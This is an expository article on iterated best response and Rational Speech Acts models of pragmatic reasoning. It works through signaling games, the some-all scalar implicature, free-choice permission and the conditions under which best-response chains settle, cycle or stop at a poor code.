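# Iterated Best Response and Rational Speech Acts: How They Derive Communication Policies and Why the Starting Point Matters

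## Signaling games, literal meaning and the problem of choosing among codes

Iterated best response (IBR) and Rational Speech Acts (RSA) are mathematical models of how people choose and interpret words in context. They belong to pragmatics, the study of what speakers communicate beyond the literal meaning of their sentences. In both models, a speaker and a listener start from the literal meanings of words and adjust to each other in steps. The speaker works out what the listener will understand, and the listener works out why the speaker chose those words. The result is a rule for choosing words and a rule for interpreting them. Usually many such pairs of rules fit together equally well, so the starting point can determine which pair results.

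### The game

Both models treat a conversation as a signaling game, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. A speaker who knows the state of the world sends a message, and a listener who does not know it responds. In the version used in *Regularized Conventions* (Jacob, Farina and Andreas, 2023), chance first draws a meaning $m$ with prior probability $p(m)$. The speaker sees $m$ and produces an utterance $u$. The listener hears $u$ and chooses an interpretation $m'$. The listener earns 1 if $m'$ equals $m$ and 0 otherwise. The speaker earns the same minus a cost $c(u)$, which can represent the effort of a long or awkward expression. *Signal to Act* (Franke, 2009) defines the game more generally, with actions in place of interpretations. For example, Bob hears what Alice is cooking and decides whether to bring red or white wine.

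A policy specifies what a player does in every possible situation. The speaker's policy, $\pi_S(u \mid m)$, gives the probability of each utterance $u$ for each meaning $m$, and the listener's policy, $\pi_L(m' \mid u)$, gives the probability of each interpretation $m'$ for each utterance $u$. Either policy can be written as a table with one row for each meaning or utterance the player might observe. Every row sums to one because the player always does something.

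Jäger and Ebert (2009), in *Pragmatic Rationalizability*, have a small example that is easy to fill in. Robin is making a curry for Sally and does not know whether she likes it mild or hot. He thinks both equally likely, and both of them want her to get the curry she likes. Suppose Sally speaks a little carelessly and Robin listens a little carelessly:

| Sally's taste | says "mild" | says "hot" |
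|---|---|---|
| mild | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| hot | 0.2 | 0.8 |

| Robin hears | cooks mild | cooks hot |
|---|---|---|
| "mild" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "hot" | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Expected communicative success is the probability that the listener ends up with the meaning the speaker had in mind:

$$\sum_m p(m) \sum_u \pi_S(u \mid m)\, \pi_L(m \mid u)$$

If Sally likes mild curry, she gets it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. If she likes hot curry, she gets it with probability 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.58. Each taste has probability one half, so the overall probability of success is 0.71, which is also the listener's expected payoff. The speaker's expected payoff is 0.71 minus the average cost of her messages, which is zero here.

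Even if Robin changes nothing, Sally can raise success to 0.8, the average of 0.9 and 0.7, by always saying "mild" when she likes mild and "hot" when she likes hot. Robin can then raise it to 1, the maximum, by always believing her.

### Two perfect codes and a useless one

A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. Sally's and Robin's final policies form a Nash equilibrium, and it is a perfect one because Sally always gets her curry. Their code is one-to-one, since each meaning has its own utterance, which the listener always understands.

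But the reverse code is just as good. Sally says "hot" when she wants mild curry and "mild" when she wants hot, and Robin cooks mild on hearing "hot" and hot on hearing "mild". Success is again 1, and again neither can do better by changing strategy alone. The payoffs don't depend on what the words ordinarily mean. With three meanings and three utterances there are six such codes, and with ten of each there are more than 3.6 million.

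There are bad equilibria as well. Suppose Sally picks her word by tossing a coin, whatever her taste, and Robin ignores the word and tosses a coin of his own. Game theorists call this babbling. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, because her word carries no information and he ignores it anyway. They succeed with probability 0.5, the same as if Robin guessed without hearing a word. When one meaning is more likely than the other, the babbling listener always chooses it. In Franke's dinner game, Alice cooks beef with probability 3/5, so a Bob who learns nothing from her brings red wine every time and is right three times in five.

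Suppose Sally follows the reversed code while Robin follows the ordinary one. When she wants mild, she says "hot" and he cooks hot, and the reverse happens when she wants hot. Their success rate is zero, which is worse than babbling, even though each is playing one half of a perfect code. Jäger and Ebert point out that this failure is consistent with both players being rational, because "pure reason" gives no basis for choosing between the codes. Picking a code at random doesn't help either, because the players' codes then match only half the time and average success returns to 0.5. With $n$ equally likely meanings and $n$ utterances, two players who independently pick one-to-one codes at random understand each other with probability $1/n$, no better than a blind guess.

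IBR and RSA both address this selection problem. The difficulty is choosing the same code as the other person without discussing it first, rather than finding a good code.

### Convention and salience

Lewis approached the problem through convention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), he defined a convention as a regularity in behaviour that everyone in a group follows, expects the others to follow and wants the others to follow so long as nearly everyone does. There must also be another regularity that would have worked on the same terms, and all of this must be common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Driving on the right is the standard example. Later work has dropped or loosened several of these conditions but, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), keeps the core idea that conventions are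 arbitrary solutions to coordination problems in groups.

The analysis explains why a convention lasts once people have it, but not how they settle on one of the possible conventions. To explain that, Lewis borrowed from the economist Thomas Schelling, who had asked people when and where they would meet a friend in New York on a given day if the two could not communicate beforehand. Most answered noon at Grand Central Station. The payoffs don't favour that answer, but people converge on it because it stands out. Lewis called such an option salient and held that precedent is a powerful source of salience, since people do what worked last time because they expect each other to do so.

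In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a theory that selects an equilibrium by rational analysis alone. If two friends must independently choose between two equally good restaurants, under this theory each friend chooses at random, so they end up at different restaurants half the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, breaking such a tie requires some input from human psychology or experience.

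Salience also has critics. Margaret Gilbert objected that noticing that an option stands out gives nobody a reason to choose it, because the other person may not choose it too. Brian Skyrms asked how it could become common knowledge that others will choose the salient option. He showed in evolutionary models that a population can settle on a signaling code without any salience, and that the population's chance initial tendencies determine which code wins. Robert Sugden replied that learning from the past already requires people to agree on which past patterns to continue, so salience is still needed.

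For ordinary words, these objections lose much of their force. Sally and Robin have both heard "mild" used of mild food thousands of times, and each can assume the other has too. Precedent is weaker when a speaker needs a meaning slightly different from the standard one. Jacob and colleagues describe a speaker who calls a colour "blue" to distinguish it from a neighbouring colour, though among other colours it would pass for purple. Even strangers understand this easily. The speaker and listener already share the standard meanings of the words, but they still have to get from those meanings to a code for the occasion.

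### The some-all game

The most common example in this literature is the word "some". Someone who says "I saw some of your children today" usually conveys that they did not see all of them, although the sentence would still be literally true if they had. The listener reasons that a speaker who had seen all the children would have said "all". Linguists call this kind of inference, from a weaker word to the denial of a stronger one, a scalar implicature.

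The some-all game reduces this to two meanings, "some but not all" and "all", and two utterances, "some" and "all". Assume for now that the meanings are equally likely and the utterances free. The literal meanings go into a lexicon, a table that records which utterances are true of which meanings:

| Meaning | "some" | "all" |
|---|---|---|
| some but not all | 1 | 0 |
| all | 1 | 1 |

The 1 in the lower left corner is there because "some" does not exclude "all". As Franke notes, a speaker can go on to say "and maybe even all of them" without self-contradiction. (Some versions of the models use lexicons with values between 0 and 1, for words that apply to a degree.)

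If both players use deterministic policies, each has four to choose from, which makes sixteen pairs. In the pair that matches actual usage, the speaker says "some" for "some but not all" and "all" for "all", and the listener interprets them accordingly. A theory that selected only this pair would explain the implicature, but standard game theory doesn't narrow the choice that far. Assuming only that both players are rational, believe each other to be rational, and so on, excludes none of the sixteen. Requiring a Nash equilibrium leaves six: the pair that matches usage, its reversal, and four pairs with pooling, in which the speaker uses one utterance for both meanings and the listener gives both utterances the same interpretation.

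Those calculations did not use the lexicon. Franke shows that adding it by forbidding false utterances, as much earlier work did, is not enough. This rule eliminates the reversed code, in which the speaker says "all" when only "some but not all" is true, and the two pairs in which the speaker always says "all". It leaves two pairs in which the speaker always says "some". In one, the listener always concludes "some but not all". A further requirement eliminates this pair: a listener who knows that the speaker cannot lie must interpret "all" as "all", even if he never expected to hear it. In the other pair, the listener always concludes "all", and neither requirement eliminates it. Hearing "some" tells him nothing, so with equally likely meanings he may as well choose "all". The speaker gains nothing by saying "all", because he concludes "all" whatever she says. Neither can do better by changing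 strategy alone, and the listener is right half the time.

Penalizing the speaker for false utterances, instead of forbidding them, changes little. The reversed code remains an equilibrium unless the penalty exceeds the one point she earns by being understood, and even with a larger penalty the stubborn pair is still an equilibrium. Franke also objects in principle that people can say false things whenever they like, so a game in which they cannot is a poor description of talk.

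### Literal meaning as a place to start

Franke instead leaves the rules of the game unchanged and puts literal meaning into the players' reasoning. He calls this the Focal Meaning Assumption. Schelling used "focal point" for an option that stands out, such as Grand Central Station, which his subjects settled on as a meeting place. For Franke, literal meaning is where players begin deliberating, but they need not end there. A listener first considers what the words literally mean and then asks whether a speaker with these interests and alternatives would have used them that way.

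How far the players' reasoning can move from its starting point depends on their interests. In a second dinner example from Jäger and Ebert, Rasmus cannot stand Sally and wants to serve her the curry she dislikes. If he believes what she says, he will cook hot when she says "mild". Expecting this, she says "hot" when she wants mild. He may expect that too and adjust, and then so may she, without end. Every policy remains defensible for both of them, and no information passes. Their reasoning also starts from literal meaning, but because their interests conflict, neither has a reason to stay near it. In the some-all game the players' interests coincide, so they have reason to depart from literal meaning only where doing so helps them understand each other.

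The proposal also partly answers Gilbert. A player who supposes that an unreflective partner would use words literally has an ordinary reason to respond to that literal use, and does not have to follow the focal option merely because it stands out. The players must still start from the same lexicon, although they no longer have to agree on a code in advance.

To make the starting point exact, the models introduce players who do not reason about anyone. The literal speaker chooses at random among the utterances that are true of her meaning. Her policy comes from the lexicon by dividing each row by its sum:

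| Literal speaker's meaning | "some" | "all" |
|---|---|---|
| some but not all | 1 | 0 |
| all | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The literal listener takes the prior, strikes out every meaning of which the utterance is false, and rescales what is left so that it sums to one:

| Literal listener hears | some but not all | all |
|---|---|---|
| "some" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "all" | 0 | 1 |

The prior affects only the listener, since the speaker already knows the meaning. If "all" had a prior probability of 0.8, the listener's row for "some" would be 0.2 and 0.8, while the speaker's table would not change.

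When the meaning is "some but not all", the literal speaker says "some" and the literal listener is right half the time. When it is "all", she says "some" or "all" with equal probability, so he is right with probability 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4. Their overall success rate is 5/8, which is higher than the 1/2 of babbling but lower than the 1 that the attested code achieves. There is no implicature yet, since a literal listener who hears "some" still assigns the meaning "all" its prior probability. But literal meaning has already broken the symmetry that made the attested code and its reversal indistinguishable, because the word "all" is true of only one meaning.

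IBR and RSA both build on this asymmetry by starting with a literal agent. The other player responds to that agent's policy, the first player responds to that response, and so on. In IBR, each player chooses a policy with the highest expected payoff against the other's. In RSA the response is soft, so better options get more probability but the best option doesn't get all of it. Jacob and colleagues observe that neither procedure searches for the policies that score highest on a stated objective. Good policies emerge because both players are assumed to run a particular algorithm from a particular starting point, which makes the starting point part of the theory. Even when the lexicon is fixed, the modeller must choose where to start. Franke runs two chains of responses, one from the literal speaker and one from the literal listener, whereas Jäger and Ebert start only from a listener who believes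 whatever he hears.

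## Iterated best response, step by step

In iterated best response, each player above depth 0 assumes that the other player stopped reasoning one step earlier, and chooses whatever works best against that player. The calculation needs one rule for speakers and one for listeners.

### The two best responses

A speaker who wants to convey the meaning $m$, and who takes the listener's policy $\pi_L$ as given, can work out what each utterance is worth to her:

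$$EU_S(u \mid m) = \pi_L(m \mid u) - c(u)$$

This is the probability that the listener chooses $m$ on hearing $u$, minus the cost of $u$. Her policy is a best response if, for every meaning, she uses only utterances with the highest value. She can treat each meaning separately, because her choice for one meaning doesn't affect the value of utterances for another.

The listener takes the speaker's policy $\pi_S$ as given and uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each meaning is after the utterance he has heard:

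$$\mu(m \mid u) = \frac{p(m)\, \pi_S(u \mid m)}{\sum_{m'} p(m')\, \pi_S(u \mid m')}$$

The listener then chooses the most probable meaning. The prior enters only his rule and message costs enter only the speaker's, but each affects the other player indirectly. For example, a listener who knows that a phrase is costly expects the speaker to avoid it when a less costly one would do.

In IBR even the literal listener chooses the most likely meaning that the message literally allows. If "all" had a prior probability of 0.8, he would take "some" to mean "all" every time, rather than four times in five. When the literally possible meanings are equally likely, he picks one at random, so his policy in the some-all game is the same as in the earlier table.

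### The two chains

Franke's 2009 version applies these rules from both starting points. Writing $S$ for speakers and $L$ for listeners, with the depth as a subscript, the chains are:

$$S_0 \to L_1 \to S_2 \to L_3 \to \dots$$
$$L_0 \to S_1 \to L_2 \to S_3 \to \dots$$

Each player responds only to the player one step earlier in its chain, so the chains never interact. A chain reaches a fixed point when further steps change neither policy, but some chains cycle instead.

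In the some-all game, with equally likely meanings and free utterances, the chain from the literal speaker begins with someone who says "some" when she means "some but not all" and tosses a coin between the two words when she means "all". The depth-1 listener knows this. If he hears "all", the meaning must be "all". If he hears "some", he calculates:

$$\mu(\text{some but not all} \mid \text{“some”}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times 1}{\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = \frac23$$

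Since 2/3 is more than 1/3, he interprets "some" as "some but not all". When the depth-2 speaker means "some but not all", saying "some" earns her 1 and saying "all" earns her 0, and the reverse is true when she means "all". She therefore uses a different word for each meaning. The depth-3 listener interprets the words as the depth-1 listener did, but with certainty, and the policies don't change after that.

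The other chain starts with the literal listener, who picks a meaning at random when he hears "some". To convey "some but not all", a depth-1 speaker earns 1/2 by saying "some" and 0 by saying "all". To convey "all", she earns 1/2 by saying "some" and 1 by saying "all". So she too uses a different word for each meaning, and a depth-2 listener who expects this interprets "some" as "some but not all" with certainty.

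| Depth | Chain from the literal speaker | Chain from the literal listener |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | speaker: "some" for "some but not all"; either word for "all" | listener: "some" as either meaning; "all" as "all" |
| 1 | listener: "some" as "some but not all" (belief 2/3); "all" as "all" | speaker: "some" for "some but not all"; "all" for "all" |
| 2 | speaker: "some" for "some but not all"; "all" for "all" | listener: "some" as "some but not all" (belief 1); "all" as "all" |

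Both chains reach the one-to-one code that matches ordinary usage, and success rises at the same rate in both. The two literal players understand each other with probability 5/8. Replacing one of them with a depth-1 player raises this probability to 3/4, and one more step raises it to 1.

The reasoning at the intermediate steps is different, however. Franke separates implicature behaviour from implicature beliefs. The depth-1 listener behaves as if "some" excluded "all" but still gives "all" a probability of 1/3. The depth-1 speaker uses "some" only for "some but not all", but expects to be understood only half the time. The players' beliefs match their behaviour only from depth 2 onward. The traditional explanation of the implicature, that the speaker would have said "all" if she had meant it, describes the depth-2 listener's reasoning. The depth-1 listener has only the weaker reason that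 the speaker might have said "all".

### A belief of two thirds

The figure is 2/3 because the two meanings started out equally likely and the literal speaker says "some" twice as often when she means "some but not all" as when she means "all". In 100 conversations, 50 on each meaning, she says "some" about 75 times, and in 50 of those she means "some but not all".

Franke compares this with a puzzle about three cards, one red on both sides, one white on both sides and one red on one side only. Someone draws a card at random and sees a red side. The other side is red with probability 2/3, because the all-red card always shows red and the mixed card does only half the time. Many people answer 1/2. In experiments by Fox and Levav that Franke cites, most participants made this kind of mistake, though small changes of wording helped them avoid it. A depth-1 listener who made the same mistake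 would be no different from the literal listener, and the chain from the literal speaker would then repeat the other chain. Franke defends the correct calculation partly because players in this model are supposed to think about each other's policies.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *RSA vs IBR*, accepts the 2/3 but objects that the listener then settles on one meaning. Someone who is 2/3 confident that the speaker means "some but not all" would bet on it at some odds but not at others, and would not treat it as settled for the rest of the conversation. Schwarz prefers RSA, in which the listener ends up with probabilities rather than having to choose one meaning. If the next speaker wants to make the listener's belief as accurate as possible, she still says "some" for "some but not all" and "all" for "all", so the same code emerges one listener later.

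How much this matters depends on what the listener is doing. If he has to bring either red or white wine, he must act on the likelier possibility, however unsure he is. If he has a safe option, Schwarz is right that he should take it. In Jäger and Ebert's example, Robin wants to know who came to a party, and the right action scores 10, the wrong one 0 and a cautious default 9. A listener who is 2/3 sure would expect about 6.7 from guessing, so he would choose the default. The next speaker would say "all" when she means all, to get 10 instead of 9, and "some" otherwise, so the listener after her could be certain. The forced choice therefore speeds up the derivation in this game, but the result does not depend on it.

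### When several options are equally good

If two options tie for the highest value, the definition of a best response does not determine which one a player will choose, but the next player still needs a belief about that choice. The calculation above assumed that the literal listener is equally likely to choose either interpretation on hearing "some". This is Franke's assumption of unbiased beliefs, under which all of a player's best policies are equally likely.

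Jäger and Ebert assume only that players hold cautious beliefs, which may give the tied policies any probabilities so long as none is zero. The policies at each depth are then all those that are best responses to at least one such belief. They argue that an outside observer knows only that Sally cannot rule out any of Robin's remaining policies, and has no grounds for saying how likely she thinks each one is. Franke assumes unbiased beliefs mainly because they keep the model simple. In *Quantity Implicatures, Exhaustive Interpretation, and Rational Conversation* (2011), Franke shows that when meanings are equally likely and there are no costs, the speaker only has to look at the utterances that could lead the listener to her meaning and pick one that leaves him the fewest interpretations.

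In the basic some-all game, both assumptions give the same result. Suppose the depth-1 speaker thinks the literal listener will interpret "some" as "some but not all" with probability $q$, where $q$ is neither 0 nor 1. When the true state is "some but not all", saying "some" succeeds with probability $q$ and saying "all" never succeeds. When the true state is "all", saying "some" succeeds with probability $1-q$ and saying "all" always succeeds. So for any such $q$, she says "some" in the first state and "all" in the second.

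Ties can also lead the two chains to different interpretations. Suppose "all" has a prior probability of 0.6. On hearing "some", the depth-1 listener gives "some but not all" a probability of 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3), or 4/7, so he still draws the implicature. But the literal listener interprets both words as "all". A depth-1 speaker who means "some but not all" therefore cannot convey that with either word, while one who means "all" succeeds with both. If she chooses between the words with equal probability in both cases, the depth-2 listener learns nothing from her choice and always concludes "all".

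To remedy this, Franke assumes that a speaker who is otherwise indifferent will say something true, which works like a tiny penalty on false utterances. The depth-1 speaker then says "some" for "some but not all" and either word for "all", as the literal speaker does, and the chains agree again. But once "all" is more than twice as likely as "some but not all", both chains end with the listener interpreting "some" as "all".

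### When the listener hears something unexpected

Bayes' rule divides by the total probability of the utterance. If the listener assumes a speaker who would never produce that utterance, this probability is zero and the result is undefined. He still has to respond, and the next speaker needs to know how he will, because she may be considering that utterance.

Jäger and Ebert's listener assumes that the unexpected message is true. If Sally has been speaking English and suddenly says something in Latin that Robin understands, he will probably believe it. But he may revise how likely he thinks each meaning is, since she must have had some reason for saying it. So any meaning that makes the utterance true remains a possible interpretation, even if it was improbable beforehand.

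Franke's 2009 version is more permissive, letting the listener respond in any way that some belief about the state of the world would justify. When his task is just to name the meaning, he may name any meaning, even one for which the utterance is false. Linglib's *Iterated Best Response*, which formalizes the 2011 model in the proof-checking language Lean, is stricter and has the listener fall back on the literal meaning. It also restricts the speaker to true utterances at every depth, whereas Franke's speaker prefers them only when she is otherwise indifferent.

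This makes no difference in the basic some-all game, because the speakers in both chains use both words, but it matters a lot in the Horn game, where the costly utterance is unused at first.

### Adding "some but not all"

English speakers can also say "some but not all". Suppose we add this longer phrase to the some-all game at a cost of 0.1, while "some" and "all" still have no cost. The phrase is literally true only of the meaning "some but not all". In practice, people still use "some" to convey "not all", so a good model should predict the implicature in this game too.

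Against a literal listener who tosses a coin on hearing "some", the depth-1 speaker's expected payoffs are:

| Meaning | says "some" | says "all" | says the long phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| some but not all | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| all | 0.5 | 1 | −0.1 |

The speaker uses the long phrase for "some but not all" and the word "all" for "all". She never says "some", so the depth-2 listener doesn't expect to hear it. Even read literally, "some" is true of both meanings, so under unbiased beliefs the next speaker again expects the listener to choose between them with equal probability. Her payoffs are the same as in the table, so she makes the same choices. The chain has reached a fixed point without producing an implicature.

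Starting from the literal speaker doesn't help. She now has two true utterances for each meaning and says "some" half the time for both, so the depth-1 listener's belief on hearing "some" falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

With cautious beliefs, the same literal listener leads to a different result. The depth-1 speaker again assigns a probability $q$ to the listener interpreting "some" as "some but not all". If that is what she means, her expected payoff is $q$ from "some" and 0.9 from the long phrase, so she says "some" if $q$ is above 0.9. If she means "all", her expected payoff from "some" is $1-q$, which is always less than the 1 she gets from saying "all". Some possible speakers therefore say "some" to mean "some but not all", but none say it to mean "all", so the depth-2 listener draws the implicature. The next speaker can rely on this and drops the long phrase, because "some" now gives her 1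 and the long phrase only 0.9.

Under cautious beliefs, the exact cost hardly matters, because any positive cost gives an optimistic enough speaker a reason to prefer "some". Under unbiased beliefs, the implicature appears only when the cost reaches 0.5, which is high for three extra words when complete success is worth 1.

Franke regards the result under unbiased beliefs as a defect and proposes a rule for how a listener should revise his beliefs after an unexpected message. The listener asks which speakers could have gained anything by sending it. A speaker who means "all" already earns 1 by saying so, so she could not gain from saying "some". A speaker who means "some but not all" earns 0.9 with the long phrase and would earn 1 if the listener understood "some" that way. The listener therefore rules out "all" and draws the implicature at depth 2. With this rule, unbiased beliefs lead to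 the same implicature as cautious ones.

Jäger and Ebert also obtain the implicature by making the players unsure about each other's payoffs. In their party example, using the long phrase lowers the speaker's payoff by 2. If the cautious default yields 9, a speaker who expects a literal reading prefers "some", because it gives her 9 and the long phrase gives her 8. If the default yields only 6, she prefers the long phrase, so "some" goes unused and the implicature disappears. But if the players do not know which of these situations the other is in, Robin has to allow for a Sally who says "some" to mean "some but not all", though not for one who says it to mean "all". The implicature then arises in both situations. As with cautious beliefs, this requires at least one plausible speaker with a reason to use the short word.

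It would be premature to conclude that cautious beliefs are better in general, because Franke has a game in which they do worse. It has the structure of a permission. A parent may be willing to let a child have only cake, only ice cream, or whichever of the two the child prefers:

| What the parent permits | "you may have cake" | "you may have ice cream" | "you may have cake or ice cream" |
|---|---|---|---|
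| only cake | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| only ice cream | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| either | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sentence with "or" is true in all three cases, but people normally take it to offer a choice. Linguists call this a free choice inference. With equally likely meanings, no costs and unbiased beliefs, the chain from the literal listener derives it:

1. The literal listener guesses between two meanings on hearing "cake" or "ice cream", and among three on hearing the sentence with "or".
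2. The depth-1 speaker says "cake" for only cake and "ice cream" for only ice cream. For either, she picks one of these two sentences at random, since each works half the time and the sentence with "or" only a third of the time.
3. The depth-2 listener takes "cake" to mean only cake, which is now twice as likely as either. He does not expect "or" at all, so he guesses among the three meanings.
4. The depth-3 speaker can no longer convey either with the shorter sentences. The one with "or" still works a third of the time, so she uses it, and the next listener understands.

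Under cautious beliefs, this chain never starts. A speaker who permits only cake may think that the sentence with "or" is more likely to convey this than "you may have cake". Any sentence that is true of a meaning is then a reasonable choice for expressing it, so the listener learns nothing beyond the literal content. Franke's rule for unexpected messages does not help, because no message in this game is unexpected under these beliefs.

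The successful derivation is also fragile, because, as Schwarz points out, it requires "only cake" and "only ice cream" to be equally likely beforehand, which nobody would normally check before interpreting the sentence. The two games require opposite treatments of ties. The model needs to allow for an optimistic speaker in the some-all game with the long phrase but exclude one in the permission game.

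### Which starting point?

The early versions of IBR also differed in where the reasoning began. According to Jäger and Ebert, Franke's 2008 version started from one particular honest speaker policy and used deterministic best responses, without the range of possible beliefs that their own version allows. Jäger and Ebert start from the set of all credulous listeners, meaning every policy that is best for someone who updates his prior on the literal truth of what he hears. More than one policy can be best if there are ties. They count a speaker and a listener together as one round, so their first listener after the credulous one corresponds to the depth-2 listener here.

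Franke's 2009 version keeps both starting points. He objects to using only the credulous listener because that chain contains no unsophisticated speakers, and he needs them to describe how children acquire language. He treats the players at every depth as predictions about people who reason that far, as well as steps in a calculation. On this view, a model that leaves out the literal speaker, or the listener who responds to her, cannot describe some of the people it should cover.

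In these examples, the choice of starting point affects the final code less than the treatment of ties does. Both starting points give the same result in the basic some-all game, and both fail under unbiased beliefs once the long phrase is available. They give different results when "all" is slightly more likely than "some but not all", but the preference for true utterances removes that difference.

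### Level-k models in economics

Economists use the same kind of reasoning in level-k models, which explain how people play games that are new to them. *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (Liu and Ziegler, 2025) describes a level-0 player as one who chooses a baseline action without thinking strategically, often at random or because the action stands out. In the classic version, a level-k player chooses the best reply to a level-(k − 1) player.

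In the standard example, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two thirds of the average wins. If unreflective players average 50, a level-1 player chooses about 33, a level-2 player about 22, and so on towards zero. Rosemarie Nagel introduced the model in 1995. Liu and Ziegler note that Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri later used "level-k" as an umbrella term that includes Nagel's model, so readers can't tell from the name alone what each player believes about the others.

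IBR is a level-k model in which the lexicon supplies level 0. Economists mostly use level-k models to find the level at which people stop, but in pragmatics the code at the end of the chain also matters, because it represents what fully competent speakers and listeners would do. Franke does not suppose that anyone works through the chain whenever they hear "some", and calls the idea "ludicrous".

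IBR also keeps the classic model's unrealistic assumption that every player is certain the other reasons exactly one step behind. In the cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), players allow for opponents at all lower levels, in proportions that follow a Poisson distribution. Franke accepts that this is more realistic but keeps the simpler assumption to make the mathematics manageable. The choice makes little difference in the some-all game. If a listener thinks the speaker may be either literal or depth-1, then on hearing "some" he gives "some but not all" a probability between 2/3 and 1, depending on how likely he thinks each type of speaker is, and he chooses that interpretation in every case.

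Some models of learning also use chains of best responses, with each player responding to what the other did in the previous round. Franke distinguishes IBR from these models. A listener in an actual conversation hears only one utterance, so he cannot learn the speaker's whole policy by watching her. In IBR, he works it out from the lexicon before she says anything.

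## When iterated best response settles, cycles or stops at a poor code

Most of the chains in the previous section settled within a few steps, but in a finite game a chain is only guaranteed to repeat itself eventually. Jäger and Ebert, like Franke, explain this by noting that a finite game has finitely many deterministic policies, and so finitely many sets of them. Each player in a chain corresponds to one of these sets, the best responses to the previous player, and each set determines the next. Once a set reappears, the sets that followed it the first time follow again in the same order.

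In the some-all game, a listener has four deterministic policies, which form 15 non-empty sets, so a chain can contain at most 15 different listeners. With three meanings and three utterances, there are 27 policies and more than 134 million sets, so the limit is too large to be a practical estimate of how long a chain will take to repeat. The argument holds only if the players follow the same rules for ties and unexpected messages at every step.

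Franke uses the term "limit prediction" for the set of policies that keep recurring in the model. If the chain repeats a single pair of policies, the limit prediction is a fixed point. Otherwise, it contains every policy in the cycle. Because these policies keep appearing however deep the reasoning goes, each is consistent with both players being rational, believing each other to be rational, and so on without end.

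### Why shared interests rule out cycles

When both players want the listener to understand, a stronger result holds. Take expected success minus expected cost:

$$V(\pi_S, \pi_L) = \sum_m p(m) \sum_u \pi_S(u \mid m)\,\bigl[\pi_L(m \mid u) - c(u)\bigr]$$

This is the speaker's expected payoff, so her best response makes $V$ as large as the listener's current policy allows. The listener's own payoff leaves out the cost. But he has no influence on which utterances she chooses, so he also maximizes $V$ when he maximizes success. If they move in turn, neither move can lower it:

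$$V(S_1, L_0) \le V(S_1, L_2) \le V(S_3, L_2) \le V(S_3, L_4) \le \dots$$

The permission game, in which a parent allows only cake, only ice cream or either, shows this at work. These are the success rates along the chain from the literal listener, with ties split evenly:

| Speaker and listener | only cake | only ice cream | either | overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| depth 1 and depth 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
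| depth 1 and depth 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| depth 3 and depth 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 7/9 |
| depth 3 and depth 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The overall success rate never falls, although the rate for a single meaning can. The depth-2 listener never understands a parent who would allow either, but his success on the other two meanings offsets this.

Even if the value $V$ never falls, it could stay level while the policies keep changing. For example, a speaker could alternate forever between two utterances that work equally well. A consistent rule for ties prevents this. If players keep their current policy whenever it is still a best response, every change strictly raises $V$, so they can never return to a pair of policies they have left. There are only finitely many deterministic pairs, so the process must stop.

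Franke (2011) proves in *Quantity implicatures, exhaustive interpretation, and rational conversation* that splitting ties evenly also works in finite games where both players have the same payoffs. Once $V$ stops rising, every utterance the earlier speaker used is still a best response, so the next speaker uses all of them and perhaps more. This growth has to end because the vocabulary is finite. The theorem also covers costs that only the speaker bears, because subtracting the same costs from the listener's payoffs would not change any of his choices.

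The argument does not apply to Jäger and Ebert's cautious beliefs, under which a player may respond to a mistaken guess about the other's policy. In the some-all game with the long phrase, a speaker may risk "some" with a listener who actually tosses a coin. She then gets 0.5, when the long phrase would have given her 0.9. For this version, Jäger and Ebert prove only that the chain eventually repeats.

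### What a fixed point guarantees

At a fixed point neither player can gain by changing policy alone, so it is a Nash equilibrium. Franke proves in the 2009 version that a fixed point without unexpected messages is also a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the speaker's policy is a best response to the listener's, the listener's policy is a best response to his beliefs, and those beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. When every utterance is in use, Bayes' rule determines every belief, and the other two conditions hold by the definition of a fixed point.

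If some utterances are unused, the proof can fail, because there may be no single belief that justifies every response the 2009 rules allow.

The 2011 version closes this gap for the basic signaling game with free utterances, which Franke calls an interpretation game. In this game, the listener interprets unexpected utterances literally. This is a best response if he considers all the meanings that make the utterance true equally likely, so every fixed point is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

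This guarantee is modest because babbling and codes that reverse the usual meanings of words can also be perfect Bayesian equilibria.

### A code that stops at two thirds

The payoff can stop rising before the players reach the best code, because each player considers only the changes they can make alone. Suppose a woman on a building site uses red, orange and green flags to direct a driver. She wants him to stop, turn left or turn right, each with probability one third, and all the flags are equally easy to use. The driver begins by taking both red and orange to mean "stop" and green to mean "turn", and when he sees green he picks left or right at random.

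Her best response is to use red or orange for "stop" and green for both turns. His best response to this is what he was already doing, so the process has reached a fixed point:

| She wants | she waves | he does the right thing |
|---|---|---|
| stop | red or orange, equally often | always |
| left | green | half the time |
| right | green | half the time |

Their success rate is (1 + 1/2 + 1/2)/3 = 2/3. They could raise it to 1 by reserving orange for left and green for right, but neither can do this alone. If she alone changes and starts using orange for left, he stops when he should turn, and the rate falls to 1/2. If he alone changes and starts turning left on orange, he turns half the times she wants him to stop, and the rate also falls to 1/2.

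This calculation splits ties evenly, so all three flags are in use and the driver needs no rule for unexpected messages. With other rules, the players may escape the poor code. Suppose she always uses red for "stop", so that orange is unexpected, and he always turns left on green. If he still takes orange to mean "stop", she cannot make him turn right, and success remains 2/3. But if he chooses among the three actions at random when he sees orange, orange gives her a one-in-three chance of a right turn, while green gives her none. She therefore uses orange for "right", he infers this and turns right, and success rises to 1.

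Both changes are necessary. If he still chose at random between left and right on green, it would work half the time, and she would have no reason to try orange.

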